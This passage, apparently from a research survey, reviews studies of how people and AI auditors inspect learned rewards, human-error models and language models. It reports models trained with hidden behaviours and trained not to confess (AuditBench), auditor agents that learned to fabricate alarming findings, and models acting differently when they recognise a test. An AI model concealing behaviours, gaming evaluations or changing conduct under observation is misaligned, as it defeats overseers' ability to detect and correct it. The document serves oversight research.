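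This comparison assumes that people err in the same way in both kinds of task, as Shah and colleagues also had to assume when they learned a planner from tasks with known rewards. That may be wrong. Someone may take the top item when choosing between identical coffees but read the whole list when choosing a surgeon, so the known-goal tasks would overstate the bias. People may also be more careful when they know that an answer is right or wrong. An overseer can reduce these differences by making the known-goal tasks resemble the real ones in stakes and difficulty. The system should also be unable to tell which tasks have known goals, or it could learn to report modest biases only where someone can check.

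## Experiments on people inspecting models

Tasks with known goals can expose a wrong bias parameter, but an overseer has to suspect the parameter before running the test. Experiments can test whether people notice a fault in a model when they can see its numbers. The experiments so far have mostly used models of apartment prices and robot rewards, which had no bias parameters to inspect.

### Apartment prices with visible coefficients

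*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest set of experiments. All four were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. The 3,800 participants were laypeople from an online marketplace for small jobs. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results.

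In the first two experiments, the model predicted apartment prices from either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The researchers built the two models to make the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so differences in people's behavior came almost entirely from how the model was presented. All participants saw all eight features of each apartment, even if their model used only two. They first guessed the model's prediction, then saw it, and then estimated the price themselves.

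People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were much better at guessing its predictions than the other groups were. The paper's test statistics and group sizes imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. At that size, a random person from this group would guess more accurately than a random person from the other groups roughly three times out of four. If guessing a model's predictions counts as reading it, the first of the three audit tasks, then a short visible model is easier to read.

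Understanding the model better did not help people use it. On typical apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it. But those who saw the short visible model followed it no more closely than those who saw the long hidden one. In the first experiment, they reported a quarter of a point more confidence in it on a five-point scale, but the second experiment did not clearly reproduce this difference.

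The researchers then showed people an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so its prediction was far too high. A good overseer would have estimated a lower price, but people who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its prediction than people who could not.

The table gives the size of this disadvantage for the same apartment in all four experiments, calculated from the test statistics.

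| Experiment | People compared | Disadvantage of visible coefficients (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices a tenth as high | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3. Own estimate before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 |
| 4. No warning about unusual apartments | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. With a warning | 403 | 0.00 |

These effects are much smaller than the effect on guessing the model's output. A disadvantage of 0.19 means that in a random pair of people, one who saw the coefficients and one who didn't, the one who saw them would correct the mistake less about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The first three experiments found no significant difference on this measure for a milder oddity, one bedroom with two bathrooms.

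### Why seeing the numbers could hide the mistake

In the third experiment, people priced all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a model, and the disadvantage vanished. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two explanations for the disadvantage. People busy with coefficients may not notice that an apartment is strange, because they have too much information to process. They may also be anchoring, which means staying close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's output when they estimated the price. Those who understood the model well had guessed high. Those who couldn't see inside it seem to have wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they had guessed lower and happened to have a better anchor.

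The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and gave half the participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The disadvantage returned among participants who didn't get the message, which counts against anchoring on one's own guess as the whole explanation. Among those who did, it disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment and was 0.16 rather than 0.35 for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Highlighting unusual cases therefore removed most of the disadvantage, and possibly all of it, though for the stranger apartment both the reduction and the remaining 0.16 could be due to chance.

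The message was also always right, because the researchers had created the strange apartments. An overseer of a value learner would need a person or program to work out which of the learner's conclusions deserve a warning.

In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had worked with the short visible model gave initial price estimates that were closer to its predictions, even though they had not yet seen those predictions. They had apparently absorbed the model's coefficients. Similarly, an overseer who studies a value learner's human model before forming a view of the person may form a less independent view. Writing down a view first is a simple precaution, but the third experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that this step made the difference.

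One result suggests that longer models are harder to audit. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature model with all its coefficients did worst at guessing its output, followed it least on typical apartments and made the largest pricing errors. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after the fourth experiment had suggested overload. They also compared this group with the other three combined, one of which had the easy two-feature model. Including that group exaggerates how much harder the eight-feature model is to work with when its coefficients are visible than when they are hidden.

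The number of features seemed to make little difference to how well people caught the model's mistakes, so the researchers dropped it from the fourth experiment. There is fairly good evidence that visible numbers can distract people, but only weak evidence that people miss more mistakes when they see more numbers.

The price model's mistake resembles the error of a rigid human model. It had no term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, much as the plain Bradley-Terry rule has no term for list order. Adding that term would have priced the apartment better but made the model harder to read. The researchers found this weakness by looking at the coefficient for bathrooms, and they say it would have been harder to find with a hidden model. Seeing the model's internals helped experts who had time to search for a failure, but laypeople going through a dozen cases did worse when they could see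 them.

Correcting a price also requires less understanding than an audit does. According to the 2021 version of the paper, a participant could give a better price without understanding why the model had gone wrong. An overseer who wants to contest a bias label has to know which number to dispute.

### Rewards with more features

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah have studied a more closely related problem, in which people try to understand a robot's objective. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes their plan to compare explanations that list a reward's features and weights with explanations that demonstrate behavior. They suggested measuring understanding by asking people to describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick out and weight the features that matter, choose the best of several paths, and demonstrate the best path themselves.

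*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that giving people the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, although full or nearly full information went with a higher workload. The paper had predicted that lists would work better for simple rewards and demonstrations for complex ones, and this result doesn't fit the second half of that prediction. Rewards with more features increased people's workload and lowered their understanding. Abstractions, which combine several features into one, supported understanding better than anything except direct information. In complex settings, they also lowered workload, and people rated them more favorably.

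Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, adds that an abstraction has to suit the task and the user. She also found that a person's reward and a robot's can agree in two ways, in their features and weights and in the behavior that results, so someone may know every feature and weight in a reward and still misjudge what the robot will do.

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) assesses an abstract explanation by its complexity, measured in bits, and its distortion, which is the average squared error in predicting rewards from it. Suppose four squares on a map have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. Grouping the two positive squares and the two negative ones lets a reader predict each reward to within 0.1, for a distortion of 0.01. Pairing 1 with −1 and 0.8 with −0.8 makes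 both groups average 0, for a distortion of 0.82. Both groupings have two regions and a complexity of one bit, but only the first helps a reader predict the rewards.

The grid experiment had 51 participants, 45 of whom were included in the analysis. They ranked features by importance, demonstrated the path they thought best, and filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental effort. Higher distortion correlated with much worse rankings (−0.83 and −0.97 in two kinds of grid) and worse paths (−0.68 and −0.63). Higher complexity correlated with more effort in one kind of grid (0.53) but not clearly in the other (0.23), though a combined analysis found the effect. In a second experiment, which had 47 participants and used colors instead of grid squares, distortion did not predict the quality of people's paths. The researchers point to the more complicated pictures in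 that task as a possible explanation.

A report on a human model can also be easy to read but hide important information. Suppose a value learner has inferred that a person has a bias of 1.9 towards the first option and a bias of 1.9 against a famous brand. When the famous brand is listed first, a summary that adds all the biases would show a total of 0, hiding two large inferred biases. Listing only the three largest biases would take slightly more effort to read but hide much less.

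More information sometimes helps, too. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports an experiment in which 124 people tried to understand a program that played a strategy game. The experiment tested two explanations, one highlighting what the program attended to and one breaking its expected reward into types. Only people who received both understood the program significantly better than people who received neither.

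### People who correct a robot

An overseer may help teach a learned reward as well as inspect it. In the user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask*, earlier demonstrations had left a robot arm uncertain about one feature of a mug-carrying task. Twelve people then gave new demonstrations by physically guiding the arm. Before asking for these, the robot either gave no guidance, showed the path it would currently take, or named the feature.

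On a normalized scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 after the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its path. People who had only watched the path often misidentified the feature that needed attention. Naming the feature did not significantly change workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred the path and two preferred no guidance.

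This study also comes closer than the others to varying the human model, because its method uses a separate rationality parameter for each feature. When the researchers analyzed the same explained demonstrations with equal parameters, the learned reward got worse by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they used separate parameters in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Much of the measured benefit therefore came from matching a more flexible human model to what people had been told, although the explanations did change how people moved the arm. The participants never saw the parameters. The robot also never named the wrong feature, so they had no faulty diagnosis to catch.

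A model of the overseer can also help a learner decide what to reveal. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) had 101 people take turns with a simulated co-teacher, so that each person's idea of what the learner knew went out of date. The learner could state one of its beliefs, and it ended up closest to the true reward when it chose the statement that would best correct the person's outdated idea. If we count only the improvement from people's own turns, these statements worked better than saying nothing but no better than a plain summary of the learner's belief. Mirenzi and Admoni also describe an earlier human study by Callaghan and colleagues, in which a robot got more informative teaching by choosing its statements using a model of the teacher's possible cognitive biases. Here a model of human error made oversight easier,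 but people were asked to judge only what the learner knew about a task, not what it believed about their biases.

### Experts and tools

Most of these participants were laypeople, but specialists may need help too. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked eleven reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions for a small game. Sometimes the practitioners also had a score for how closely each function's ranking of examples matched a person's, from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for the reverse order. With the score, they were 41% more successful at choosing reward functions that led to good behavior, and they reported less mental effort.

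This tool would be less useful here because it treats the person's rankings as correct, whereas a value learner with bias parameters is designed to disagree with some of them. If the learner infers that someone favors whichever option comes first, its reward should agree less with that person's raw choices. A low score would therefore fit a sound correction and a rationalization equally well.

Other proposals for checking learned rewards have not yet been tested to see whether people can use them. *REVEALE* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) has a person approve or reject a system's explanations of its reward. For example, a car that has only encountered dogs with their owners may have learned to stop for the pair but not for a dog alone, and an explanation could reveal this. The procedure assumes that the person's feedback is accurate, which an experiment on overseers would need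 to measure. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) tested its explanations on a neural network instead of a person.

AI-assisted inspection has advanced quickly, but there is little controlled evidence about the people doing the inspecting. In *DECODE* (November 2026), three interpretability researchers judged a selection of the 16,384 features that an analysis tool had extracted from a language model, and software extended their judgments to the rest. The developers understandably chose case studies over a controlled user study because the task demands so much expertise. But with only three experts and no comparison group, the case studies can't show whether the software helps people find more errors or spreads their mistakes faster. No direct replication of the apartment experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026,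 with or without an AI assistant.

Asking people which model they find clearer would not show which one is easier to audit, because someone can prefer a solution and still miss an error in it. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) reports an exploratory study of 73 people in which the complexity of solutions to optimization problems was related to which ones they preferred as interpretable. That study measured preference, and participants in the first apartment experiment trusted the clear model more but corrected it less.

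### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies asked people to find mistakes in human models with different numbers of bias parameters. Extra features and extra bias parameters both lengthen the list an overseer reads, so the findings on workload probably apply here too. The findings on spotting mistakes are harder to apply. Anyone who has rented a home would find three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment odd, but most people wouldn't notice anything unusual about a first-position bias of 1.886, and they have no market price to compare it with.

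A direct test could keep the models' predictions identical, as the apartment experiments did. It could use a simulated shopper who picks coffee A over coffee B 80% of the time when A is at the top of the list. As before, the value difference and the biases must add up to 1.386. Overseers would all see the same choices, along with one of three human models: a rigid one with no bias parameters, one with a single parameter for first position, or one with eight bias parameters. The shopper has the other seven biases too, but their effects cancel in this choice, so all three models fit equally well.

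The researchers then plant one wrong value. They can do this in two ways, and a fair experiment needs both. Because the total is fixed, an error in the bias forces an equal and opposite error in the value difference.

| Planted error | True value difference and bias | Learned value difference and bias | Picks A from the bottom: true rate | Picks A from the bottom: predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
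| A real bias is missing | −0.5 and 1.886 | 1.386 and 0 | 8% | 80% |
| The bias is invented | 1.386 and 0 | −0.5 and 1.886 | 80% | 8% |

A model can either omit a bias the shopper has or include a bias the shopper doesn't have. In both cases, an assistant would give the shopper the wrong coffee. All three models can make the first error, and the rigid model always does. Only the two flexible models can make the second, so that part of the experiment compares a model with one bias parameter to a model with eight.

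Overseers need more evidence to find either error, so they could order any three tests from a menu of ten, such as reversing the list or hiding the brand. Reversing the list exposes both errors, so the experiment would measure whether people think to choose it. An overseer inspecting the rigid model sees no bias on the screen to suspect. An overseer inspecting the model with eight biases sees too many, and if they picked three at random to test, they would include the wrong one only 37.5% of the time.

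After inspecting the model, the overseers would predict what the assistant will do, say whether a value is wrong, and correct it if so. Half the cases should contain no error, and the score should be the share of cases with errors that an overseer flags minus the share of error-free cases they flag. Otherwise, someone who rejects everything would look like an excellent auditor.

The experiment would need around 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the disadvantage in the first apartment experiment. Effects on reading are easier to detect because they are larger, and an effect of 0.9 standard deviations takes only about 20 people per group. A small study could therefore easily show that a simple model is easier to understand but miss a real difference in how many errors people catch.

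The results would be more useful if some overseers wrote down what they think the shopper wants before seeing the model, and if some had an AI assistant that flags suspicious parameters. Unlike the warnings about strange apartments, a few of these flags should be wrong, so that researchers can tell whether overseers check them. A later round could replace the simulated shopper with real people who receive a known goal, make the choices and then audit the model of themselves. They would know things about their own choices that no other overseer does, but they might be less willing to admit that they just picked the top option.

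## Audits of reward models and language models

Anyone who tried to run that experiment on a working chatbot would find no bias parameters to inspect. Developers train a standard reward model on raters' choices by minimizing

loss = −ln(probability of the choice the rater made)

The probability comes from the Bradley-Terry rule, which has no term for length, flattery or fatigue, so the human model is about as rigid as it can be. But the reward is extremely flexible, because a large network can give a high score to almost any pattern in a text. Some of the simulated value learners had the reverse design, with a short list of candidate rewards and a detailed model of human error.

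### How a bias gets into the reward

A rater's bias affects the learned reward differently depending on whether the network can detect the cause of the bias. The rater who picks A 80% of the time when it is at the top and 60% when it is at the bottom picks it 70% of the time in random order, and the fitted difference is 0.847 instead of 0.896. The network scores each answer separately and never receives its position, so the bias shrinks the learned difference a little but doesn't become part of the reward.

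A reward model can reward length, tone and confidence because they are in the text. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices gives the longer answer a reward 0.405 higher. Nothing in the fitted model distinguishes this gap from one due to correctness.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace such a shift through training. Suppose that a fraction f of the comparisons come from raters whose circumstances make them more likely, by an amount δ, to prefer a certain style of answer. The share of labels favoring that style rises from p to p + fδ, and its lead in the reward model rises by

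ln[(p + fδ) / (1 − p − fδ)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a share of 50% becomes 53%, and the lead rises by 0.12. Developers then tune the chatbot to score well, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, the extra 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favored answer over the other by exp(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, a three-point shift in the labels more than triples those odds.

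Collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift, because the shift is in the average. It is also harder to measure when raters work under the same conditions. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments within a group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Agreement between raters is a poor check for the shift, since people under the same pressure may all lean the same way.

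The paper's hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading about violence all day, come to prefer answers that validate the user immediately and delay any advice. One of its five predictions is that a rater's preference for such answers grows with their exposure to disturbing material, which only someone with a company's internal records could test. Another, which anyone could test, is that affected chatbots answer this way when prompts are about crisis or loneliness but not when they are neutral.

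This proposed audit has no findings yet. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, not from people who rank chatbot answers, and a company may simply have chosen a warm tone. The evidence for absorption in general is better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views.

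Even if the hypothesis proved correct, the effect of strain would not necessarily be a mistake, since a rater who has had a terrible day may judge a distressed user's needs better than a rested rater does.

### What an explicit bias term would add

Developers could give the human model a term for length:

log-odds of picking A = r(A) − r(B) + b · [length(A) − length(B)]

The reward r can also depend on length, so the data don't determine b, even though it looks like a number an overseer could read and dispute. Adding 0.3 × length to the reward and subtracting 0.3 from b leaves every prediction unchanged, so a bias towards long answers and a genuine preference for them fit the data equally well. The value of b then depends on the prior, or on accidents of training such as how quickly the network learns to detect length.

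A term for list order or for hours on shift doesn't have this problem, because the network isn't given that information. If developers randomize the order and give raters some of the same pairs at the start and end of a shift, the overseer can estimate both terms from the data.

Explicit terms would therefore make it easier to audit influences outside the text. For influences inside the text, they would help only alongside other evidence, such as questions with known answers or a rater's revised judgment after someone points out that the longer answer adds nothing. Without such evidence, including a parameter called "length bias" could be worse than leaving it out, because an overseer might wrongly assume that it measures length bias.

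### The Alignment Auditor

The Alignment Auditor is the most developed attempt to audit a reward as a range of possibilities. Bou and colleagues tested it on language models they had trained with a known reward, using reinforcement learning to make each model's text less toxic as scored by a classifier. The original and trained versions of each model then continued the same prompts, with about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per continuation. The audit treats each pair of continuations as if someone had compared them and preferred the trained model's.

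It describes each continuation by features, which are averages of the language model's internal activity, and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The Bradley-Terry rule links this reward to the recorded preferences, with a fixed temperature, α, in place of the rationality parameter. The pairs arrive in five rounds, and the distribution over weights after each round is the prior for the next.

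To measure ambiguity, Bou and colleagues add up the logarithms of the weights' variances. For the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, this sum was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after the five-round procedure. Because the sum covers many weights, a large drop can reflect a modest change in each one. If each of the 2,048 numbers in the model's internal state has one weight, the typical standard deviation fell from 0.95 after one round to 0.80 after five. The larger Llama-3.1-8B reached −1,285, which the researchers interpret as a better-identified reward. But on the same assumption it has 4,096 weights, so the typical standard deviation is 0.85, slightly wider than the smaller model's 0.80.

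The contraction is also weaker evidence than it seems. Write precision for 1 divided by the variance. Under the approximation that the audit uses, a fully fitted round changes the precision of each weight as follows:

new precision = old precision + the sum over all pairs of α² · p(1 − p) · d²

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, d is the difference in that one feature, and p(1 − p) is an average over the current distribution. No term in the sum can be negative, and none depends directly on which text won. The distribution therefore narrows whatever the labels are. Bou and colleagues suggest treating any widening as a sign of conflicting data or a wrong model, but a fully fitted round can't widen it.

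Meaningless labels can narrow the posterior faster than labels that mostly agree. With a single weight, a prior standard deviation of 1, and α and d both equal to 1, 100 labels from coin tosses leave a standard deviation of about 0.20. If 90 of the 100 labels agree, it is about 0.29, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. Contraction measures how much the data would determine if the comparison rule and its temperature were correct.

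With exact Bayesian calculation, the same pairs lead to the same distribution whether they arrive in one round or five. So if both runs used the same pairs, the difference between −196 and −897 came from the approximation, not from the evidence.

### Uncertainty tests and retraining

The audit's other tests are harder to pass by default. In one, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and checked which signal best separated the resulting texts from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separation was 0.55 to 0.58 using the toxicity classifier's score, 0.63 to 0.70 using the average inferred reward, and 0.86 to 0.88 using the variance of the inferred reward. An overseer with only the average would have missed many of the cases that the variance picked out.

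The variance of a text's score also had a correlation of 0.989 with the text's distance from the training data, largely because of how the variance is calculated. It is the sum of each squared feature times the variance of its weight, so an unusual text gets a high variance even before the audit uses any preference data. A high variance is a useful warning that a text is unfamiliar, but it wouldn't reveal a bias present in all the familiar ones.

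The most convincing test retrains the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from round one, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it had with the true reward. Predictive accuracy would have been a poor guide to this difference, because single-round inference predicted 76.0% of pairs correctly and the five-round procedure 75.2%.

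Retraining shows what behavior a reward produces when a model is optimized for it, which few other audits do. But Bou and colleagues could call the outcome a success only because they had a toxicity score to compare it with. If the labels had come from people who mistook polite wording for harmlessness, the retrained model would have been polite, and the audit would have confirmed that the recovered reward matched what the raters had rewarded.

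### What happens when the bias is free

The width of the distribution can depend heavily on the human model. Suppose someone chooses between A and B 100 times, always with A at the top, and picks A 80 times. If the value difference has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, a model without a bias term estimates that difference with a standard deviation of 0.24. Adding a first-position bias with the same prior triples the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.72, even though the choices are the same.

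| Choices | First-position bias | Standard deviation of the value difference | The same, if the approximation ignores correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, A always at the top | Fixed at 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10,000, A always at the top | Fixed at 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100, A always at the top | Free | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 10,000, A always at the top | Free | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 100, A at the top in half | Free | 0.22 | 0.22 |

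A hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as precise when the bias is fixed, but makes almost no difference when the model must also estimate the bias, because the data determine only the sum of the value difference and the bias. Reversing the order of the options in half of the choices (the person picks A 60% of the time when it is at the bottom) reduces the estimate's standard deviation to 0.22 with no extra data. The flexible model makes the overseer's estimate look less certain at first, but it also shows that more of the same evidence won't help.

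The last column shows how the Alignment Auditor's approximation can understate uncertainty. It gives every weight its own variance and ignores correlations between weights. When A is always at the top, the value difference and the bias are strongly correlated, since one has to fall if the other rises. The approximation calculates the uncertainty about the value difference as if the bias were fixed, and gives 0.24 instead of 0.72. With 10,000 choices it is wrong by a factor of almost thirty. Someone who added a bias term to this audit without changing the approximation could get a different estimate of the person's values with no warning that it was mostly a guess. Tracking the correlations between value and bias parameters would fix this, and takes little computation if there are only a few bias parameters.

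### Finding out what a reward model rewards

Other audits take a trained reward model and try to describe what it responds to, rather than inferring a reward from behavior. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Eric Michaud, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell did this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. They found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment. The maps also often highlighted irrelevant changes in the reward, which led the researchers to suggest that rewards may need their own methods of interpretation.

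A map of highlighted words still leaves the overseer to guess what the words have in common. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe it in a sentence. The explainer reads two answers that a reward model has scored and proposes behaviors that might account for the difference, such as "restates the user's situation". Another language model tests each proposal by adding the behavior to the lower-scoring answer, whose score should rise, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, whose score should fall. Proposals that pass both tests become positive examples for further training of the explainer, and an equal number of failed proposals become negative ones.

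The researchers tried this on three reward models, with three explainers each. The trained explainers' proposals passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for the general-purpose model GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The proposals predicted which answer the reward model had preferred with 82% to 92% accuracy. So an explanation can predict a reward model's preferences well and still fail when someone tests it by changing the text. The edits may have caused some of the failures, but an overseer who receives such an explanation should ask whether it passed both tests.

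The method used 50 pairs of answers scored by one of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B, to derive six patterns that a chatbot could exploit. They include padding an answer, making the wording more formal, repeating the user's circumstances, and sounding more definite ("should expect" instead of "can expect"). He and colleagues then added one of the patterns to each of a set of answers that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the answers people had chosen. Its score on a benchmark of such exploits rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Most of that gain probably came from the extra training, since an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2%. On a second benchmark, which measures bias in AI judges, the original model scored 69.0%, compared with 70.1% after training on ordinary data and 74.5% after training on the altered answers, so the alterations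 accounted for most of the improvement.

This gives overseers a list of suspected biases in plain English, which a standard reward model doesn't provide. But the biases can be hard to interpret. The list includes a preference for padding, while a separate summary of the same reward model's general preferences includes one for direct answers without unnecessary commentary. Both preferences may be real, in different contexts, but a reader of the two lists can't tell which will apply in the next case.

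Someone also has to decide which preferences are biases. Here a language model decided, by looking for patterns that seemed unrelated to answer quality. One pattern on the list is adding a numerical range of uncertainty. In the paper's example, the added confidence figure has no basis, so it deserves no reward. But an honest range improves a weather forecast, so a reward model that learned to ignore all such ranges would be worse.

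RewardExplainer also can't show where a preference came from. The network may reward padding because raters liked it, or because padded answers in the training data happened to be better for other reasons. An overseer could find out by showing raters the original and padded answers side by side. Raters who prefer the padded answer can explain why, but if they don't prefer it, the training caused the error. Nobody has yet tested whether explanations from RewardExplainer, or from most other tools for explaining rewards, help people make better decisions.

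### Audits with no human model

Most audits of current language models look for bad behavior without examining the reward. These audits don't use a model of human error, so they can't go wrong by assuming a false one. The auditors judge behavior by what they themselves consider acceptable.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such audits work on 56 language models, each trained to have a hidden behavior, such as deferring to users, opposing AI regulation, or being secretly loyal to a country. There are 14 behaviors, with four versions of each. Some versions learned the behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all were further trained not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

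| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| A helper model that starts many varied texts for the target to complete | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
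| A tool that shifts the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools for reading or changing a model's internal activity helped somewhat with the easiest targets, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On harder targets, tools that had helped before often made the AI investigator perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence that the investigator then failed to use. The investigator sometimes hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't form the right hypothesis from the evidence it had. This resembles the apartment experiments, in which people who saw a model's coefficients corrected its worst mistake less, although an AI investigator may fail for different reasons than a person.

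Having the models complete varied texts exposed more than 80% of the behaviors learned from documents, perhaps because those models could reproduce parts of the documents' descriptions of the behaviors. It helped much less with behaviors learned from conversations, especially after the stronger training against confessing. A chatbot that picks up a bias from raters has usually read no description of it, so it probably resembles the models that learned from conversations.

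Which tool works best also depends on the behavior. The investigator found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs when it had the Petri summaries, which let it read longer conversations, and in 17 when it had only chat. We would expect a reward model to absorb this habit from raters who like agreement. But the summaries made the investigator worse at finding an excessive concern for animals.

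Every target in AuditBench has a hidden planted behavior, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, address this by including targets without planted behavior. Their first attempts had failed. An AI auditor rewarded for producing worrying conversations learned to manufacture alarming findings, and when they rewarded it only for identifying the planted behavior, it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

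Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and half of the training targets were innocent. The resulting auditor, a version of Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The realism score of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus 4.6. It also improved on AuditBench's harder kind of target, models with behavior trained into their weights.

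The trained auditor mostly stopped pushing for confessions and ran controlled experiments, changing one aspect of a scenario at a time and observing how the answers changed. Reversing a list to expose a bias toward its first item is the same kind of experiment. The auditor only has to change what it tells a machine, so no person has to experience the scenarios.

But training an auditor on a judge's comparisons has the same weakness as training a chatbot on a rater's comparisons. If the judge prefers investigations that sound thorough, the auditor can learn to sound thorough. The score for false alarms partly protects against this, because it depends on whether the target had a planted behavior.

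### What a test measures when the model recognizes it

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a practice that combines fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. Fixed tests are easy to repeat and compare, but cover only the risks someone has listed. Monitoring shows what a model does in real work, including things nobody thought to test, but only in situations that come up. An adversarial audit can search for problems that the other two methods miss, as AuditBench's investigator does, but it may not find them.

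A fixed test also assumes that a model behaves the same way outside it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, checked this for six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, although we might expect a model to behave better when it recognizes a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

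Inferring a language model's values from its behavior is difficult because behavior also depends on beliefs. In a hypothetical example, an agent respects a warning in 80% of real tasks but in only 60% of tests, where it takes the warning for part of a puzzle. Fitting a model with no term for beliefs to the tests would give a preference for respecting warnings of 0.405 in log-odds, less than a third of the 1.386 for real tasks. The Alignment Auditor would make the same mistake if its samples came from such tests, and its distribution would still narrow.

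A better cognitive model of the agent would include its belief about the purpose of the test, much as Lang and Forré include an evaluator's beliefs about what an AI system did. The separate effects of value, position and belief are much easier to estimate in language models than in people. An auditor can ask fresh copies the same question a thousand times, with the options in both orders and with different stated purposes, and no copy remembers the earlier answers. But the results are still hard to interpret. If an agent respects more warnings after learning that the test measures caution, it may have corrected a misunderstanding, or it may be giving the testers what they want.

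Recognizing a test can also influence a model without appearing in what it writes. Anthropic reported that in 43% of transcripts from automated audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the 43% figure and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or in which direction, the model's behavior changes. The objection is reasonable because OpenAI's results show that the direction isn't obvious.

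Outside checks on these methods are beginning. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff of the independent research organization Transluce will work at OpenAI for six weeks to examine how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Such a review can establish whether a test detects flattery, but determining whether the raters who rewarded flattery were making a mistake would require records that a behavioral test doesn't produce, such as who compared the answers, in what order, and what they said when asked again.
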